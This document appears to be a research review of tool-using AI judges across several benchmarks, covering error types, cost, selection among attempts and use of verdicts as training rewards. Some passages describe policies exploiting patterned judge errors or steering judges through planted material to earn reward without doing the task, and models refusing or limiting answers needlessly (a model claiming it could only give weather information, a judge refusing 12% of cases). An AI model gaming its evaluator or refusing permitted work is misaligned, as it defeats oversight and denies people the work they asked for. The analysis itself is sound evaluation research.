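Across all six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Llama often called the useless tool, which may explain much of its loss. Flash-Lite rarely called it, but its accuracy fell even more. Without the tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, which measures wind speed, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

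The researchers suggest that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. A short instruction saying that tools are optional and don't restrict the model's own knowledge raised Llama's score from 38.0% to 83.6% and Flash-Lite's from 23.4% to 64.4%. The instruction had a drawback for some models, such as GPT-OSS 20B, which called the tool on 72% of the questions that needed it, down from 94%.

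These models were answering simple questions, so the size of the effect may differ for judges. It could still explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses 25 points on V\*Bench when it gets tools it rarely calls. To test that, researchers could offer it a currency converter instead of a zoom tool. If its score still fell to about 50%, the cause would be the presence of tools or the longer prompt rather than bad crops.

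The same control can also reveal gains that don't come from evidence. A prompt that describes tools may encourage a judge to slow down and check each requirement. If a judge improves as much with a currency converter as with access to the files, file access didn't cause the improvement.

### Controls for a fair comparison

AJ-Bench's task of moving an image to the right side of slide 2 shows how researchers could separate the explanations:

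| Possible reason for a gain | Control |
|---|---|
| clearer instructions | give the static judge the same advice about what counts as success |
| more computation | repeat the static judgment until it uses as many tokens as the judge with tools |
| more information | give the static judge the final description of the screen and a screenshot |
| the presence of tools | offer only tools that can't help, such as a currency converter |
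| different training | train a second copy of the model on the same cases without tools |
| a newer model | run the same new model with and without tools |

If the static judge does as well as the judge with tools once it has the description of the screen, it needed that evidence but didn't need to find it itself. A developer could then save the final screen with every trajectory and use a cheaper static judge. If the judge with tools still does better after all the controls, being able to choose what to inspect probably helps it.

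The last control matters because results from older models can understate or overstate how much tools help newer ones. GPT-4o had no notable gain from direct access to search and code in 2025, while GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 13 points on AJ-Bench with a fairly simple harness. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that newer models use tools better, but it is a reason not to assume GPT-4o's failure still applies. Newer models may also need fewer tools because they read screens and long documents better. Sanayei and colleagues repeated their comparison with eight models, and SAURON came first with all of them, which is much stronger evidence than a result from one model.

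## Judges' errors and their effect when verdicts are used as rewards

A judge that opens the right file can still misread it. Shi and colleagues sorted the wrong verdicts that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave on AJ-Bench, when it had tools, into four types. The table shows each type's share of the errors, in percent:

| Part | Needed tool call missing | Wrong tool | Output misread | Right evidence, wrong conclusion |
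|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 12 | negligible | 57 | 31 |
| Deep web search | 4 | 2 | 40 | 54 |
| Files | 5 | 2 | 56 | 37 |
| Databases | 6 | 3 | 48 | 42 |
| Presentations | 22 | negligible | 67 | 11 |
| Text documents | negligible | negligible | 67 | 33 |
| Spreadsheets | 20 | negligible | 60 | 20 |

DeepSeek almost never picked the wrong tool. Misread outputs and wrong conclusions make up at least 78% of the errors in every part, so most errors occur after the judge has called its tools. The office figures are rough because they are based on very few errors. For example, the shares for presentations are consistent with a total of nine errors.

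The categories are rough too. In one file task, an agent has to fix a bug in a neural network's code, where one layer expects 256 inputs instead of 512. The agent changes something else. The judge reads the whole file and traces the data through several layers, but never checks the faulty one. Shi and colleagues count this as a misread output, although they say the judge lacked the knowledge to recognize the bug.

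Another case seems to be a software failure. The agent had to find a maths paper and rename it answer.html, but never renamed anything. The judge searched for the file and wrote that the agent had not created it, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens before it gave a final verdict, or that the program picked up an earlier output.

The task about duplicate files is a clearer example of a judge drawing a wrong conclusion from good evidence. The agent had left one copy of each duplicated file in the main folder, but the checking script required it to move every copy. The judge read all the files and compared their hashes, short codes that match when the contents match. It found seven pairs and confirmed that one file from each pair was still in the main folder. It considered both readings of the instruction and noted that a file with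 duplicate content isn't unique, which is the script's logic. But it decided that the agent's reading was "defensible and consistent" and accepted the work.

No further tool call would have changed that verdict, because the judge already had all the evidence. It needed a clearer rule.

### Right verdicts from poor checks

The failure analysis covers only wrong verdicts, but a judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. If the judge had rejected the duplicate-files work because it misread a folder name, AJ-Bench would still have given it full credit, since its verdict would have matched the label. You and colleagues warn that a verdict can look well supported even when the evidence behind it is flawed.

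A benchmark could catch some of these cases by storing the deciding evidence with each item. A program would then check whether that evidence appears in the judge's tool results:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge saw the deciding evidence | probably a sound check | misread or misjudged the evidence |
| Judge did not see it | luck, or a clue in the candidate | incomplete check |

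This would be easy for ARMBench-VL's question about the chart on page 16, but harder for AJ-Bench's timeline task, where the deciding evidence is every file in the folder. A judge may also take a sound but unexpected route, such as confirming a film's release date on another website. The stored evidence would have to allow for alternatives, or people would have to review the exceptions.

In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), agents edit the sequence of a small antibody to follow a design brief. Each brief has three or four mandatory requirements, such as at least three electrically charged residues (building blocks of the protein) in the loops that bind the target. A judge checks each design against each requirement, and must copy out the requirement and support its verdict with numbers from a tool call. A program separately checks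 the same requirements.

Six judges from the Claude and GPT families each assessed up to 1,900 combinations of design and requirement. All six caught every violation in the cases they judged. Five raised no false alarms, but 5.4% of the violations GPT-5.6 Luna reported were not real. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 12% of the cases, and the researchers left those out.

The program also shows the minimum number of tool calls a task needs. Alpman and colleagues counted each judge's calls above that minimum and divided them into repeated calls, separate calls that the judge could have combined, and calls to tools the task didn't need. Most judges made few extra calls. This count measures waste, but it can't prove that a check was sound, since a judge could make the right number of calls and misread every result.

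These judges probably did so much better than DeepSeek because their task left little to interpret. The tools can measure every requirement, and many requirements have an exact threshold. The models are also newer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the clearer requirements.

### When tools change the kind of error

Tools can reduce one type of error and increase another. On deep web search, DeepSeek wrongly rejected 49% of correct items without tools and 17% with them, but the share of incorrect items it accepted rose from 21% to 36%. GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern on broad web search. With tools, it accepted fewer incorrect items (18%, down from 40%) but rejected slightly more correct ones (41%, up from 37%).

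In training, false positives are usually more dangerous than false negatives. If a judge accepts a certain kind of bad answer, training makes that kind more common, and the problem grows as the judge accepts the new ones too. A good answer wrongly rejected is a lost example, but the policy can still learn from others. A candidate can also influence a judge through the material the judge reads, which gives the policy another way to earn reward without doing the task.

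The harm depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a policy writes 100 items and only ten are correct. At DeepSeek's error rates on deep web search, the judge would reward these numbers:

| | Correct items rewarded, out of 10 | Incorrect items rewarded, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 5 | 19 |
| With tools | 8 | 32 |

Most of the reward goes to incorrect items whether or not the judge uses tools. But a correct item is still more likely to be rewarded than an incorrect one, by 30 percentage points without tools and 47 with them. If the errors are random, they average out over many examples and the policy learns from that gap, so training with the tool-using judge should work better despite its extra false positives.

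If the errors follow a pattern, the policy can exploit it. The judge might, for example, accept any release date that comes with a link to a well-known film site. A policy that learned to add such links could get its incorrect items accepted far more than 36% of the time. AJ-Bench can't test for this, because its candidates are fixed rather than generated by a policy that learns from the verdicts.

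### Choosing among ten attempts

Using a judge to select among finished attempts is simpler than using it for training. Zhang and colleagues tested selection in their VeriHarness paper on five benchmarks of long office and coding tasks, where an agent must produce something like a report, a spreadsheet or a code change. A model made ten attempts at each task. Every selection method chose from the same ten attempts and used the same model that had made them. No method could see the reference answers or the grading criteria.

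VeriHarness runs the model in two separate checking roles. The disagreement resolver looks for points where the attempts differ and checks them against the source files. The consensus challenger looks for points where all the attempts agree and tries to show that those points are wrong. A fresh run of the model then reads both sets of findings and chooses an attempt.

In the paper's worked example, the task asks for a company's revenue in 2025. Two attempts give 100 million from a draft report, and another gives 120 million from the final version. All three give the amount in dollars. The resolver finds that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is correct. The challenger checks the source and finds that the currency should be euros. A vote would have got both the amount and the currency wrong.

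The scores below are averages over the five benchmarks:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| One judge reads all ten | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Pairwise tournament | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, which compares pairs by criterion | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Judge with access to the environment | 49.4 | 51.6 |
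| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, selection and revision | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, chosen by the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Attempts selected with VeriHarness scored higher than the average attempt, by 4.4 points with Gemini and 4.1 with Claude. Access to the environment alone produced about half of that gain. VeriHarness also had the highest selection score on every benchmark with both models. With Gemini, the judge that could open the files did no better than LLM-as-a-Verifier, which only read the attempts.

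Selecting with a perfect judge would have gained 15.5 points with Gemini and 13.5 with Claude. Even VeriHarness achieved only a little under a third of those gains.

Most of the graders rely at least partly on models to score, so some of the gain could reflect biases in those models. SpreadsheetBench 2 is an exception, since its grader recalculates each workbook and compares it with a reference. VeriHarness gained 4.2 and 3.3 points on that benchmark, which suggests the improvement is real.

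### When all ten attempts agree

Zhang and colleagues also examined individual claims in Claude's attempts at APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks. When all ten attempts gave the same value for a claim, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts differed, at least one was right on 74% of the claims, but the most common value was right on only 47%. A model graded correctness, so the exact figures are uncertain.

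Agreement between attempts is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The same caution applies to AJ-Bench's labels for broad web search, although the six models that voted on them should share fewer mistakes than ten attempts by one model.

Choosing among attempts can't fix an error that they all contain. On the 154 APEX-Agents tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer, VeriHarness's selection gained only 0.6 points, compared with 6.1 on the 262 tasks where the answers differed. The full system can therefore also edit the attempt it chooses, which raised the total gains to 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude.

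The consensus challenger never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it missed many shared errors. In about 70% of those misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step. The tool worked and the judge interpreted the result correctly, so the failure was in choosing what to check. When Zhang and colleagues let the system write new checking instructions based on its past failures, it added a warning that recalculating a value and getting the same answer as the ten attempts doesn't confirm the value.

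### Selection accuracy and cost in maths

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge that checks maths solutions in two directions. A forward agent starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the last. A backward agent starts from the final answer and checks whether it meets all the conditions in the problem. Both can run Python. The researchers trained a single model, Qwen3-4B, to play both roles. Its reward depended only on whether its verdict was right (1) or wrong (−1), with no bonus for calling a tool.

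To choose among candidates, the system uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" in its verdict. This table shows how often each judge picked a correct solution from 128 candidates, in percent:

| Judge | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Verifier, 4B | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning without tools | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
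| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores each step | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| INF-ORM-70B, scores the whole solution | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |

On MATH500, Agentic Verifier's lead over the best reward model that scores whole solutions, INF-ORM-70B, should be 23.6 points. The paper reports 25.2 because it uses Skywork-V2-Llama-8B for the comparison, which did slightly worse than INF-ORM-70B. Agentic Verifier's 6.6-point lead over its own base model is a more useful figure. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, a static judge that scores each step did better than Agentic Verifier. On AIME24, Agentic Verifier beat that judge by only two problems out of 30.

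Tools account for only part of the improvement. Zhang, Fu and colleagues report that a version without Python did much better than the base model. The full system makes only 1.6 tool calls per solution on average, so it relies mostly on reasoning.

That extra work is expensive:

| Version | Tokens per solution | Tool calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2,560 | 0 | 119 |
| Forward agent only | 4,114 | 0.9 | 159 |
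| Backward agent only | 4,235 | 0.7 | 164 |
| Both agents | 8,349 | 1.6 | 323 |

The times come from one A100 graphics processor handling 128 solutions at once. The full system uses 3.3 times as many tokens as the base model, or more than a million to judge all 128 candidates for one problem. The main results don't include a base model with the same token budget.

The same experiment shows how false positives can hurt selection. With EurusPRM-Stage1, another judge that scores each step, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.0% with 32 candidates to 66.3% with 64 and 62.5% with 128. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the judge rates too highly. Accuracy with Agentic Verifier rose from 73.8% to 79.0% on MATH500 over the same range.

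### Checking the work of junior bankers

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that decide whether a piece of work meets each criterion on a long checklist. Its benchmark, BankerVerifierBench, has 24 investment-banking tasks with 2,464 criteria in total. Two practicing bankers judged every criterion separately and agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

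This paper introduces Gandalf, one of the judges that Sanayei and colleagues later compared with SAURON. Gandalf works in the same environment as the agent but can't change the agent's files. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf had an F1 of 0.892, again calculated for unmet criteria, and cost $49 to run on the whole benchmark, while Archipelago had an F1 of 0.765 and cost $145.

Much of the saving comes from checking many criteria in one session, so the judge doesn't have to open the same spreadsheet repeatedly. Larger batches cost less, but the judge makes slightly more mistakes. With Gemini 3 Flash, reducing the batch size from 64 criteria to 16 raised F1 from 0.858 to 0.880 and the cost from about $10 to $26. Batches of four cost $72 and scored only 0.870.

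Gandalf's error rate also depends on what it has to check. It was wrong on about 5% of criteria about whether a number matches its source, but on 15% of those that require tracing a value across several sheets or files, which is hard even when a judge can look at the final files. The other judges had error rates of 14% to 29% on the tracing criteria.

Dücker and colleagues also switched off two of Gandalf's features: written advice about banking conventions and access to the environment's special tools, such as its market-data service. Neither feature made a clear difference to F1. The tools may have been redundant, because Gandalf could still open the agent's files, which often contained the data the agent had retrieved. The advice made Gandalf stricter, so it caught more unmet criteria but also rejected more that the agent had met.

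On a private set of personal-assistant tasks, the static judge Autorubric scored 0.934 for $1.43, close to Gandalf's 0.955 at about a fifth of the $7.68 cost. Autorubric read the agent's full trajectory in this study. For many of these tasks, the judge has to decide whether the agent sent a message or booked an event, and the trajectory often contains enough evidence to tell.

A judge's cost matters more in training, where the judge has to assess every attempt. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf costs about 41 cents per banking task, so judging eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would cost about $33,000, not counting the attempts themselves. Slow verdicts also delay training, because the policy can't learn from an attempt until the judge has assessed it.

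In selection, by contrast, generating the attempts can cost more than judging them. Zhang, Han and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 for every ten. Using VeriHarness to choose among ten attempts cost $1.44 with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude. These prices include discounts for text the model has already processed, and would be about three to four times higher without them.

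### Does benchmark accuracy predict useful gains?

You and colleagues caution that high scores on benchmarks of fixed response pairs may not predict gains in selection or training. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment with story judges, for example, the judges that agreed with the labels more often usually trained worse policies.

Selection and training use a judge's scores differently. *SWE-RM* (2025), which presents a reward model for coding agents, argues that a judge that is good at picking the best attempt may still not work well in reinforcement learning. The judge also needs to separate good attempts from bad ones throughout the range, and its scores should match the real chance of success.

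Suppose a coding agent makes four attempts at a task and only attempt A works:

| Judge | A (works) | B (fails) | C (fails) | D (fails) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Generous judge | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

Both judges select A, so they are equally good for best-of-N selection on this task. But GRPO reinforces every attempt that scores above the group's average, so training with the careful judge reinforces only A, while training with the generous judge also reinforces B and C.

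*SWE-RM* provides some evidence that a reward model built with this in mind can help. It judges code without running it, yet it improved the trained agent's success rate by three percentage points more than feedback from running the code did. A possible reason is that a near miss and a hopeless attempt both fail a test but can receive different scores from a reward model.

A judge's accuracy can fail to predict useful gains even when the judge makes no errors. In the antibody study, giving the design agents tools raised the share of designs that met every requirement by about 30 percentage points, but the share with better predicted binding than the starting sequence fell by 4.2 points. A judge that checked those requirements without error would have rewarded the higher pass rate and missed the decline in predicted binding.

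AJ-Bench's own error rates show that a gain in F1 can be a poor guide to selection. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time and a developer picks at random from the candidates that the judge accepts. If the error rates stay the same, this is how often the developer would get a successful one:

| Judge and part | Gain in F1 from tools | Success rate without tools | Success rate with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
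| DeepSeek-V3.2, deep web search | 19.2 | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini, presentations | 31.2 | 21% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini, spreadsheets | 17.5 | 16% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini, broad web search | 5.1 | 15% | 27% |

DeepSeek's F1 on deep web search rose by 19 points, but its verdicts would be no more useful for this kind of selection. GPT-5-mini's F1 on broad web search rose by only five points, yet the developer's success rate would almost double. The difference comes from false positives, which matter much more when most candidates fail. The spreadsheet figure is uncertain because it depends on only about 19 failed trajectories.

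This calculation is no substitute for testing the judges by using them to select an agent's work or train a policy, which Shi and colleagues don't do. They only compare verdicts with labels. Dücker and colleagues say they didn't test whether more accurate verdicts lead to better-trained agents. VeriHarness improves selection, but it doesn't score each attempt, so it would need changes before it could provide a reward.

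None of these studies measures benchmark accuracy, selection results and effect on training all for the same set of tool-using judges. It is also unknown how quickly a judge's error rates change once a policy starts learning from the judge's verdicts.
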